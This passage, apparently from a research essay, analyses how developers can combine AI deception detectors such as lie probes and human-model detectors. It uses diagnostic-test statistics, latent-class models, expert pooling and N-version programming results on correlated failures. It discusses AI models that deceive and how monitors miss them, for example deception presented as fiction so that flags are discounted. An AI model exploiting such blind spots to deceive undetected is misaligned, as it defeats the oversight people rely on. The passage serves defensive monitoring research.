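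Dependence between detectors can also help. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two coronavirus tests, one for viral genetic material and one for antibodies. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, by which time the virus may be gone, so one test works best when the other fails. The two AI detectors might complement each other similarly. A lie detector misses a misleading true statement, but choosing such a statement requires the AI to attend closely to what the user believes, which could make it easier for the human-model detector to catch. Whether this benefit outweighs the difficulties the detectors share is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between kinds of deception.

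The example has so far treated false alarms as independent, but they may not be. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a standard deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. A human-model detector could easily flag the same stories, since writing fiction also uses a human model. Suppose the false alarms have a correlation of 0.2 and the misses are independent again. Both detectors then flag 4.1% of honest answers instead of 2%. The chance of deception given two flags falls from 65% to 48%, which is only slightly higher than the 46% given the lie detector's flag alone.

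### Scores and compounding errors

A flag discards information, because a score just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it. To see what happens when developers combine the scores themselves, it is convenient to assume that honest answers get scores that follow a bell curve, and that deceptive answers follow the same curve moved up by d standard deviations. The larger d is, the better the detector separates the two groups. The AUROC is then

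AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random scores, and the difference between them varies more than either one does. A detector with d = 1.5 has an AUROC of 0.86.

For several detectors, let Δ be the column of their separations and Σ the table of correlations between their scores, measured within the honest answers or within the deceptive ones. If the correlations are the same in both groups, the best combined score is a weighted sum, and its separation d satisfies

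d² = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

This is another instance of the Neyman–Pearson result. *On the Optimal Combination of Elliptically Distributed Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy* derives the likelihood ratio for normally distributed scores. Under the assumptions made here, ranking answers by that ratio gives the same order as ranking them by that weighted sum.

For equally good detectors with equal correlations, the weighted sum is the average. Averaging five detectors with d = 1.5 leaves the distance between honest and deceptive answers at 1.5 but reduces the noise, the variation unrelated to deception. If the noise is independent, its variance falls to a fifth, d rises to 3.35 and the AUROC reaches 0.99. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6 of its original value, so d is 1.94 and the AUROC is 0.91.

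The gap between 0.99 and 0.91 is large at a strict threshold. If the developer tolerates false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, one detector catches 20% of the deceptive answers, five independent ones catch 85%, and five correlated ones catch 35%. Adding more detectors of the same kind doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of them would have an AUROC of 0.93, the same as two independent detectors.

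Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the departures matter most at strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents that use tools, reports a probe for falsified claims with an AUROC of 0.979. Under the bell-curve model, such a probe would catch about 79% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 71% at 1%. The probe actually caught 56.8% and 18.9%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the false-alarm rates are for neutral turns in a conversation and the detection rates are for whole sequences of actions. But the bell-curve model seems better suited to showing how errors combine than to predicting how many deceptive answers a real detector will catch.

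A developer would also have to calculate the correlations in Σ separately for honest and deceptive answers. When the two are pooled, good detectors agree simply because they are both right. Two conditionally independent detectors with d = 1.5 would show a correlation of 0.36 in a sample that is half deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues trained sixteen probes for different kinds of deception, such as bluffing, forgery and white lies, and sorted them into groups that gave similar scores. Within the groups that contained several deception probes, the correlations ranged from about 0.53 to 0.85. These figures pool honest and deceptive answers, so they suggest a good deal of shared noise but don't show how much.

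### Shared noise that cancels

With two detectors, the formula for d² can be rearranged to show what the second one adds:

d² = d₁² + (d₂ − ρd₁)²/(1 − ρ²).

The part of the second score that is predictable from the first is ρ times the first score. Subtracting it leaves a remainder whose noise is independent of the first score. This remainder separates honest from deceptive answers by d₂ − ρd₁, and its noise has variance 1 − ρ². The second detector therefore helps more the further d₂ is from ρd₁, whether above or below it.

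The table shows the combined AUROC when the first detector has d₁ = 1.5, and so an AUROC of 0.86 alone.

| Second detector's AUROC alone | Combined AUROC, independent noise | Combined AUROC, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (d₂ = 0) | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.74 (d₂ = 0.9) | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.86 (d₂ = 1.5) | 0.93 | 0.88 |

A better second detector is always more useful when the two detectors' noise is independent, but when the noise has a correlation of 0.6, the most useful of the three second detectors is the one that cannot detect deception at all. The middling detector adds nothing, because its separation of 0.9 is exactly the separation we would predict from the first score. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* gives a milder example from medicine, in which raising the correlation between two useful predictors from −0.1 to 0.2 lowers the AUROC from 0.795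 to 0.770.

The useless detector helps because it measures the first detector's noise. The best combination is the first score minus 0.6 times the second. Since the second score is the same on average for honest and deceptive answers, the subtraction leaves the distance between them at 1.5. It also shrinks the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.8, which raises d to 1.5/0.8 = 1.875 and the AUROC to 0.91. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of deceptive answers caught rises from 20% to 33%. If a developer averaged the two scores instead of subtracting, this would add noise and the AUROC would fall to 0.72.

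Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so knowing a patient's age still helps a doctor interpret the reading. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) sets out the simplest version, in which one measurement contains the signal plus a disturbance and another contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly.

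A developer whose lie probe gives more false alarms on fiction is in much the same position as the doctor. Suppose 1,000 of the assistant's 10,000 answers are stories, and deception is equally common in stories and elsewhere. Knowing that an answer is a story then doesn't, by itself, help predict whether it is deceptive. Suppose also that the lie probe catches 80% of deceptive answers in both settings, but flags 32% of honest stories and only 2% of other honest answers, which averages to the same 5% false alarm rate as before. If the developer doesn't know the setting, a flag means a 46% chance of deception. A reliable fiction detector would show that the chance is 68% outside a story and 12% inside one. The "either" and "both" rules can't use this information, because the developer now has to take a flag from the lie probe more seriously when the fiction detector does not flag the answer.

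The subtraction works only if the fiction score doesn't respond to deception. If, as Murphy guessed, lying activates circuitry that a model otherwise uses for fiction, a fiction score taken from that circuitry would rise with every lie, and subtracting it would remove the deception detector's response to lies along with its false alarms on fiction. A system could also present its deception as a story, and the developer would then discount flags raised by real deception.

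If used as the fiction score, the human-model detector would respond to both deception and storytelling, because both draw on a model of the user. Its signal about deception is a reason to add its score to the lie detector's, but the noise the two detectors share from storytelling is a reason to subtract it. In the middle row of the table, these effects cancel exactly, so the human-model detector adds nothing to the lie detector even though it carries real information about deception. A developer therefore cannot judge the human-model detector by its accuracy alone.

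A more specific detector would avoid the conflict. Smith and colleagues point out that actors and novelists expect their audience to know that what they say is fiction. A human-model detector that could detect whether the assistant expects the user to believe a statement would score stories low and deception high. Its score would then be evidence of deception in its own right, and the developer would no longer need to use it in two ways with opposite signs.

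Developers can also remove noise while they train the probe. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected that obedience was a source of this noise. Models usually tell the truth when they follow instructions, so a probe may learn to detect obedience instead of honesty. In one test, the model is instructed to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones. Almost all the earlier probes tested scored below chance because they classified the obedient answer as the true one.

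They then trained a probe on simple facts, including examples whose instructions demanded a false answer, so that following instructions no longer correlated with answering truthfully. They tested it on Llama 3.3 70B playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When true and false answers followed the same character description, the new probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for the best earlier probe. On another model, however, one earlier probe did almost perfectly on all three of their tests for misleading cues but still ranked most of the characters' answers the wrong way round. There are probably other sources of noise that nobody has identified.

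This probe would not solve the problem of harmless fiction. Von Klinski and his co-authors deliberately count a character's false claims as lies, because they may mislead users whatever the model's reason for making them. A developer interested only in strategic deception would still need a way to tell whether the user knows the story is fiction.

### A detector that fires on almost everything

The fiction detector was useful despite having a likelihood ratio of 1, but a human-model detector for a chatbot might have the same ratio and be useless. Suppose it reports any use of a representation of the user, and flags 98% of deceptive answers and 98% of honest ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.98 = 1, and a clean result has a ratio of 0.02/0.02 = 1. If the detectors are conditionally independent, neither result changes the odds, even though the human-model detector has a sensitivity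 of 98%.

Combining the other detector with the lie detector doesn't make it useful. If the developer flagged only the answers that both detectors flag, they would lose 8 of the 400 deceptive answers that the lie detector catches and avoid 9 or 10 of its 475 false alarms. Ignoring a random 2% of the lie detector's flags would have the same effect.

Unlike the fiction detector, this one hardly varies. It gives a clean result for just 2% of honest answers, so even if the lie detector had wrongly flagged all of those answers, combining the two would only lower the false-alarm rate from 5% to 3%.

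## Combining tools whose error rates are not known

The worked example in the last section gave the lie detector a sensitivity of 80%. A real developer would measure this by planting lies and counting how many the detector flags, and would then have to assume that the figure also holds for lies nobody planted. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), an answer counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right, so a sensitivity measured this way is the share of instructed lies that the probe catches. The paper also scores its probes on other kinds of lie, such as a model claiming the opposite of its established description of itself. A good score there would show that a probe isn't limited to one kind of planted lie, but the developer would still have to assume that it catches unplanted lies at the same rate,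 because these lies are planted too.

Medicine has the same problem. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* distinguishes a test's accuracy on laboratory samples of known status from its accuracy on a random member of the population of interest, and warns that the first can be high when the second is low. For a deception detector, the accuracy measured on test cases could be either too high or too low. Smith and colleagues think a detector could catch all strategic deception and still miss trained reflexes, so a bad score on planted lies, which may be trained reflexes, wouldn't prove it useless.

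What a developer can do about this depends on whether they have labelled cases, unlabelled results, expert opinions or almost nothing.

### With labelled cases

A detector's score is usually not a probability, and calibration turns it into one. The developer fits a curve to labelled answers, typically

log-odds of deception = a + b × score,

so that about 10% of the answers that get a probability of 10% really are deceptive. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, describe a simple error that calibration can correct. A model reports odds of 16 to 1 when its evidence justifies only 4 to 1, so its log-odds are twice as large as they should be, and halving them solves the problem.

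A calibrated probability also depends on the base rate of deception in the labelled set. If half of the labelled answers are deceptive, a flag from the lie detector in the example means a 94% chance of deception, compared with 46% at the earlier base rate of 5%. A developer who knows that the base rate in use is 5% can correct for this by multiplying the odds by 1/19, but still has to assume that the sensitivity and specificity are the same in use as on the labelled set.

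Logistic stacking puts several detectors into one formula and fits all the weights together:

log-odds of deception = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂.

If s is 1 for a flag and 0 for a clean result, the example's error rates imply b₀ = −6.3, b₁ = 4.3 and b₂ = 2.6. Two clean results leave log-odds of −6.3, a probability of 0.18%, as before. Because stacking fits the weights jointly, it doesn't count the same evidence twice. If the second detector were a copy of the first, their two weights would add up to the weight of one detector.

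The lies that both detectors miss matter most for reassurance, and they are also the rarest answers in the labelled set. In the example, the two detectors would both miss only about two of 100 labelled lies. Even if none of the 100 got past both, the true joint miss rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

### When equal weights do better

Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the labelled sample. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that a plain average of forecasts frequently beats more sophisticated combinations, which often overfit. The number of labels needed to justify fitting depends on how much the detectors differ. Suppose, on the bell-curve model of the last section, that one detector has a separation of 1.5 and another 1.0, with independent noise. The best weights give an AUROC of 0.899 and equal weights give 0.894. By a rough calculation, fitted weights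 overtake equal ones once the developer has about 30 labelled lies and 30 labelled honest answers. With ten detectors, five with each separation, the developer needs about 140 lies and 140 honest answers.

Equal weights do badly when one detector is much better than the rest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. On one data set, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best single judge 84.2%. Equal weights do even worse with a detector like the fiction detector, because they add a score that the developer should subtract. But finding the best judge takes labels too. When labels are scarce, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that it is usually better to use them to calibrate the whole panel than to pick the judges that seem most accurate.

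Weights that suit one model may not suit the next. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which concerns whether models can recognise a test, used about 130 labelled transcripts to choose the best set of up to five questions for each of six models. Even the question chosen most often was chosen for only five of the models, and it was no better than chance for the sixth.

Sometimes a detector has nothing to judge. For example, a reply that is a question asserts nothing that could be a lie, so the lie detector's failure to flag it carries no information. The developer should then use the human-model detector alone. If deception is as common among such replies as elsewhere, a clean result from that detector lowers the chance of deception from 5% to 0.87%. Recording the lie detector's result as clean too would give 0.18%, almost five times too low.

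### Without labels

Error rates can sometimes be inferred from the pattern of agreement between detectors, even if nobody knows which answers are deceptive. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for observers compiling patient records. Their method starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority verdict on each case. It estimates each observer's error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for each case, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. This is called a latent-class model because the true class of each case is not observed.

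Two detectors applied to one set of answers produce four combinations of results. Their shares add up to 100%, so only three are free to vary, but there are five unknowns: the base rate and the sensitivity and specificity of each detector. *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* gives the same count for two malaria tests. Very different situations can therefore produce identical results. In the running example, both detectors flag 550 answers, only the lie detector flags 325, only the human-model detector flags 3,700, and neither flags 5,425. Each column of this table describes a situation that produces exactly those counts.

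| | Original example | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 500 | 2,000 |
| Lie detector: sensitivity, false alarms | 80%, 5% | 29%, 4% |
| Human-model detector: sensitivity, false alarms | 90%, 40% | 78%, 34% |
| Deceptive answers that both miss | 10 | 312 |
| Chance of deception after two clean results | 0.18% | 5.7% |

More answers of the same kind would not help tell the columns apart. A third detector could, because three detectors give seven free frequencies for seven unknowns. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that a second set of answers with a different base rate could also help. If each detector has the same error rates in both sets, two detectors give six free frequencies for six unknowns. In general, R detectors with constant error rates need at least R/(2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) sets of answers, each with a different base rate.

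The benefit of a second set is easiest to see geometrically. The shares of the four combinations in each set can be plotted as a point. Each set's point is a mixture of two others, one for purely deceptive answers and one for purely honest ones, so all of these points lie on a single line. Two sets with different base rates determine the line, and the two pure points are the only points on it where the detectors' results are independent. If the base rates are equal, both sets give the same point, which is not enough to determine the line.

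The calculation finds the two pure points but not which one represents deception. Swapping them fits the data equally well, so Hui and Walter suggest assuming that the standard test is better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's model to AI judges, uses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote.

Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a study in a school district and 1,322 from one at a sanatorium. They estimated base rates of 2.7% and 71.7% for the two groups, and miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1% for the two tests. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The method did less well in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024), which applied it to two machine-learning classifiers on breast cancer data and compared the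 estimates with the truth. The estimated error rates for one classifier were within about 3 percentage points of the true rates, but the estimated base rates were 82% instead of 64% in one group and 3.5% instead of 12% in the other. The second base-rate error would be more worrying in a safety estimate, because it makes a problem look less than a third as common as it is.

A developer could try the method on two sets of conversations, one ordinary and one designed to tempt the model into deceiving. The base rates of deception should differ between the sets, but the error rates probably would too, since deception under strong temptation may be cruder and easier to detect. The method also needs a lot of data. According to *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a study of cattle tuberculosis, estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points without known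 cases takes around 50,000 samples, even when the two populations have quite different base rates.

### When the detectors are dependent

All of this assumes conditional independence, and when that assumption fails, the detectors tend to look better than they are. Suppose the example's detectors have a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, and the developer also applies Hui and Walter's method to a second set.

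| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate in the first set | 5% | 4.6% |
| Lie detector's miss rate | 20% | 12.8% |
| Human-model detector's miss rate | 10% | 5.2% |
| Answers both miss, as a share of deceptive ones | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Chance of deception after two clean results | 0.5% | 0.06% |

The method attributes all agreement between the detectors to their being right, so it counts many of their shared misses as honest answers. The final figure is a ninth of the correct value, and even lower than the 0.18% developers would get if they knew the true error rates but wrongly assumed independence. The wrong model fits the data perfectly, so no amount of data would reveal the error.

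Adding a third population doesn't solve this. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* compares two coronavirus tests in three groups of people, which gives nine free frequencies. Its model has seven unknowns plus two terms for dependence between the tests, so there are as many unknowns as frequencies. But all three groups still lie on the same line, and once the results at its ends need not be independent, the data can't determine where the ends are. A Bayesian analysis can still produce an estimate by adding prior assumptions about the error rates, but the estimate then depends on those assumptions.

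With four or more detectors, dependence between them can show up in the data, but standard checks often misidentify which detectors are dependent. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Assuming independence inflated the estimated sensitivities of those two, with a median error of 9 percentage points. The usual checks identified the right pair only 10–12% of the time and wrongly implicated the other two tests 50–65% of the time. They were better at detecting that something was wrong, doing so for 65–74% of the models.

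*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) recommends allowing for dependence even when researchers aren't sure it exists, because doing so reduced precision only slightly in its simulations. Choosing which form of dependence to assume is harder. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on diagnosing schistosomiasis, reports that different forms give substantially different estimates, and that ten or fewer tests are rarely enough to tell the forms apart. It discusses adding some cases of known status, which for a lie detector would again require labelled lies.

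As with averaged scores, correlated errors limit what extra detectors add. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. The average correlation between Kohli's nine judges was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong about 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. A latent-class model that assumes independence would be almost certain of the wrong answer on those items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems showed a significant difference only if one ignored the shared errors. They advise choosing the voting method on trusted examples before using it on new data.

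The hidden class may not be deception. Keddie and colleagues point out that other parasites can cause false positives on several tests at once. Similarly, a lie detector and a human-model detector may both give false positives on fiction. In the earlier example, 10% of the assistant's answers were stories and only 5% were deceptive, so a model with two classes could easily separate stories from everything else. The developer would then get a precise estimate of how often the assistant writes fiction instead of how often it deceives.

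### With expert judgements

Suppose two experts, or two calibrated detectors, each report a probability that a system is deceptive. Linear pooling takes the average of the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds instead. A third option is to multiply the odds, which is right if the reports rest on independent evidence and a common prior π:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π.

The last factor is needed because each report already includes the prior, which would otherwise count twice.

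| | Reports of 10% and 10% | Reports of 0.01% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 10% | 15% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 10% | 0.65% |
| Multiplied odds, prior of 50% | 1.2% | 0.004% |
| Multiplied odds, prior of 5% | 19% | 0.08% |

The entries in the first column seem to conflict because each row concerns a different question. Tammet and colleagues show that linear pooling is correct when just one of the reports applies and nobody knows which, as when each report is right for one of two meanings of an ambiguous question. Logarithmic pooling is correct when both sources rely on the same evidence, so that the second adds nothing. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets logarithmic pooling as averaging the sources' evidence. Multiplying the odds adds the evidence up instead. If two experts both start at 50% and separate investigations bring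 each of them down to 10%, the combined evidence brings the probability down to 1.2%. If they both start at 5% and rise to 10%, each investigation has found something suspicious, and together the findings raise the probability to 19%.

A developer who receives two reports of a 10% chance of deception has to ask what the experts believed beforehand and what they looked at before combining the reports. The choice of combining rule matters more for safety than for ordinary yes-or-no questions. Tammet and colleagues prove that the linear, logarithmic and even-prior rules always agree on whether the result is above 50%. But a developer who tolerates a 5% chance of deception would accept the system if the rule gave 1.2% and reject it if the rule gave 10%.

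Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology reports that logarithmic pooling typically beats linear pooling on real-world forecasts, perhaps because it gives more weight to experts who assign something a very low probability. In the second column, this lets one very confident expert outweigh another who is seriously worried. That may be reasonable for forecasters whose past predictions have been checked against outcomes. It is riskier for deception in advanced AI, where nobody has a track record that would justify a figure of 0.01%.

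Each method also has a formal defect. With linear pooling, the result depends on whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling. Logarithmic pooling avoids this problem, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) explains, but it gives inconsistent totals. Suppose one expert puts 8% on deception by lies, 2% on deception by true statements and 90% on honesty, and another reverses the first two figures. Pooling the three possibilities logarithmically gives a total of 8.2% for deception, although both experts put it at 10%. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula avoids both defects.

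### Reporting a range

A developer with few labels and no reliable experts can still give a range for each input and calculate the resulting estimates. The table shows these calculations for the chance of deception after two clean results. Each row except the last varies one input and keeps the others at their values in the original example. False alarms are assumed to be independent in every row.

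| Input | Range | Chance of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% to 10% | 0.04% to 0.4% |
| Miss rates, lie and human-model detector | 10% and 5%, to 40% and 30% | 0.05% to 1.1% |
| Overlap of misses | Independent to complete | 0.18% to 0.9% |
| False-alarm rates, lie and human-model detector | 2% and 30%, to 10% and 50% | 0.15% to 0.23% |
| All of these together | | 0.007% to 6.9% |

The upper end of the last range is almost a thousand times the lower, but giving only the 0.18% figure would overstate how much is known. The rows above it show that uncertainty about false alarms hardly matters after two clean results, so the developer should focus on finding deceptive answers that the detectors miss and checking whether they miss the same ones.

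The extremes require every input to take its best or worst value at once. To get a narrower range, the developer can give each input a probability distribution, draw thousands of combinations, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. The draws should account for correlations between the inputs. If planted lies are easier to detect than real ones, both miss rates are probably higher than measured, and their overlap may also be greater. Drawing each input independently would make this combination look much rarer than it is.

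Weaker assumptions can sometimes still give a useful bound. *Confidence bounds for the sensitivity lack of a less specific diagnostic test* (2010) assumes only that one test is no more specific than another. If that test also flags fewer subjects, it must detect fewer of the real cases, whether or not the two tests' errors are independent.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Main assumption | What happens if it fails |
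|---|---|---|
| Calibration and stacking | Labelled cases resemble those in use | Probabilities look precise but describe only planted lies |
| Equal weights | Detectors are about equally good, and all scores rise with deception | Weak detectors dilute a good one, or add noise that the developer should have subtracted |
| Conditional use | The developer can tell when a detector has nothing to judge | A missing result counts as evidence of honesty |
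| Latent-class model | Detectors err independently, with the same error rates in every set | Shared misses make the detectors look too sensitive, or the model finds fiction instead of deception |
| Linear pooling | Only one of the reports applies | Independent evidence gets too little weight |
| Logarithmic pooling | The reports rest on the same evidence | Independent evidence gets too little weight, and one overconfident report can dominate |
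| Multiplied odds | The reports rest on independent evidence and a known common prior | Shared evidence counts twice |
| Ranges | The true values lie within the ranges, and the developer allows for links between them | The result looks more certain than it is |

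## What safety engineering has found about independent checks

Engineers dealt with shared errors long before AI lie detectors existed. A programming mistake can make an aircraft's flap computer fail, and a spare computer running the same program would fail in the same way. In the 1970s, researchers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system follows the majority. The Airbus A310's flap controls used two such programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways turned signals red around Gothenburg when two such programs disagreed.

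N-version programming detects mistakes by comparing the outputs of separately written programs. If the programs all make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it, so the method depends on the assumption that they fail on different inputs.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple missile defence system from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a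 million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million test cases.

The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

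The overlap varied greatly between pairs. One Virginia version failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine versions failed on all of those inputs, although it failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs overall. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably have shared none. The versions in another pair failed 1,149 and 9,656 times but shared only 15 failures, close to the 11 expected by chance. An average correlation would describe neither pair well, so a developer has to measure the overlap for the detectors they plan to use.

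This overlap would be hard to predict by reading the programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. Yet this mistake made two or more versions fail together on only eight inputs.

Proponents of N-version programming disputed the experiment for years. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students objected that the programmers were students working on a small problem, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-version experiment, only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson answer, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can cause failures on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't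 show whether the versions fail independently. They found no evidence that the UCLA experiment had tested independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test it, with 20 versions, and also rejected it. A better process might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had no measurements to show that it did.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this particular problem, not that using several versions is useless. On average, a group of three versions failed on 0.004% of inputs, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%, more than 600 times lower than for a single version. An engineer who assumed independence would still have had a more reliable system than a single version, but it would have failed far more often than they expected.

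Cost long limited experiments with many versions of a program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started these experiments again.

### Why separate development is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions programmers might write that fail on input x. It measures how difficult the input is. For a given input, two separately developed versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

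P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is how often separately developed versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often, on average, than the first term alone would suggest.

The same applies to detectors. Suppose half of all deceptive answers are easy, and detectors never miss them. The other half are hard, and each detector independently misses 40% of those. Each detector then misses 20% of deceptive answers overall. If misses were independent across all deceptive answers, two detectors would both miss 4% of them. But they both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the hard answers and none of the easy ones, which is 8% overall. If one detector misses an answer, the answer must be hard, so the other detector has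 a 40% chance of missing it, not 20%.

Assuming independence underestimates the miss rate by a larger factor as the developer adds detectors. Three detectors all miss the same 3.2% of deceptive answers, when the predicted figure is 0.8%, and five all miss 0.5%, when the predicted figure is 0.03%. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and the system has to fail on fewer than one in a billion. A majority vote of five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen when some inputs are harder than others.

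A majority vote can miss more lies than a single detector on the hardest cases. If each detector misses 60% of a certain kind of lie, a majority vote of three misses 65% and a vote of five misses 68%. Flagging an answer when any of the five detectors fires would miss only 8%, but it would also raise more false alarms.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to versions developed by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties for methods A and B, then

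P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the table, detector A misses 40% of the first half of deceptive answers and none of the second. Detector B misses 20% overall in every case, but which answers it misses varies.

| B's misses in the first half | B's misses in the second half | Both miss, overall |
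|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 8% |
| 30% | 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 30% | 2% |
| 0% | 40% | 0% |

In the middle row, A is much more likely to miss answers in one half than in the other, but B is equally likely to miss any answer, so their misses are independent. A developer who already has detector A should therefore look for a second detector that does well where A does badly. For example, if A is a lie detector, a human-model detector might catch misleading true statements that A misses.

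Improving two detectors can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between them. Suppose 5% of deceptive answers get past every detector, and two detectors miss the other answers independently. If each detector misses 20% of all deceptive answers, 7.4% get past both. If the developer halves each detector's miss rate to 10% but both still miss that 5%, 5.3% get past both. If all misses were independent, the share getting past both would have fallen from 4% to 1%.

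### Allowing for common causes

Physical components can also fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Nuclear risk analysts deal with this by adding an allowance for common causes. In the simplest version, the beta-factor model, they assume that a fraction β of each component's failures has a cause that disables all similar components at once. If each of two components fails with probability p,

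P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p².

Suppose each of two emergency pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If β, the share of each pump's failures that come from a common cause, is an illustrative 10%, both fail together about once in 10,000. A third pump would hardly help, since the common cause would disable it too.

Similarly, if two detectors each miss 10% of deceptive answers and β is 20%, both miss the same answer 2.6% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The allowance is useful because a developer who wants to claim less overlap then has to provide evidence for it. Analysts can base β for pumps on operating records, but there are no comparable records of deception by highly capable AI.

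Testing can't always establish how often two checks fail together. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one lie in a million gets past both of two detectors, a developer would need to test them on about three million representative lies and find that none got past both.

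### Two arguments for one claim

Engineers sometimes support a safety claim with two separate arguments, or legs, so that one can make up for weaknesses in the other. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, engineers run the system on thousands of simulated demands, and a procedure called an oracle checks whether each response is correct. The verification leg is a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification.

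The test oracle or the specification may be wrong, and doubts about the two are usually linked because a misunderstanding about what the system should do can affect both. Littlewood and Wright assume the worst case, in which a wrong oracle never reports a failure and every program passes verification against a wrong specification. They then calculate how confident an expert should be in the claim if both testing and verification succeed.

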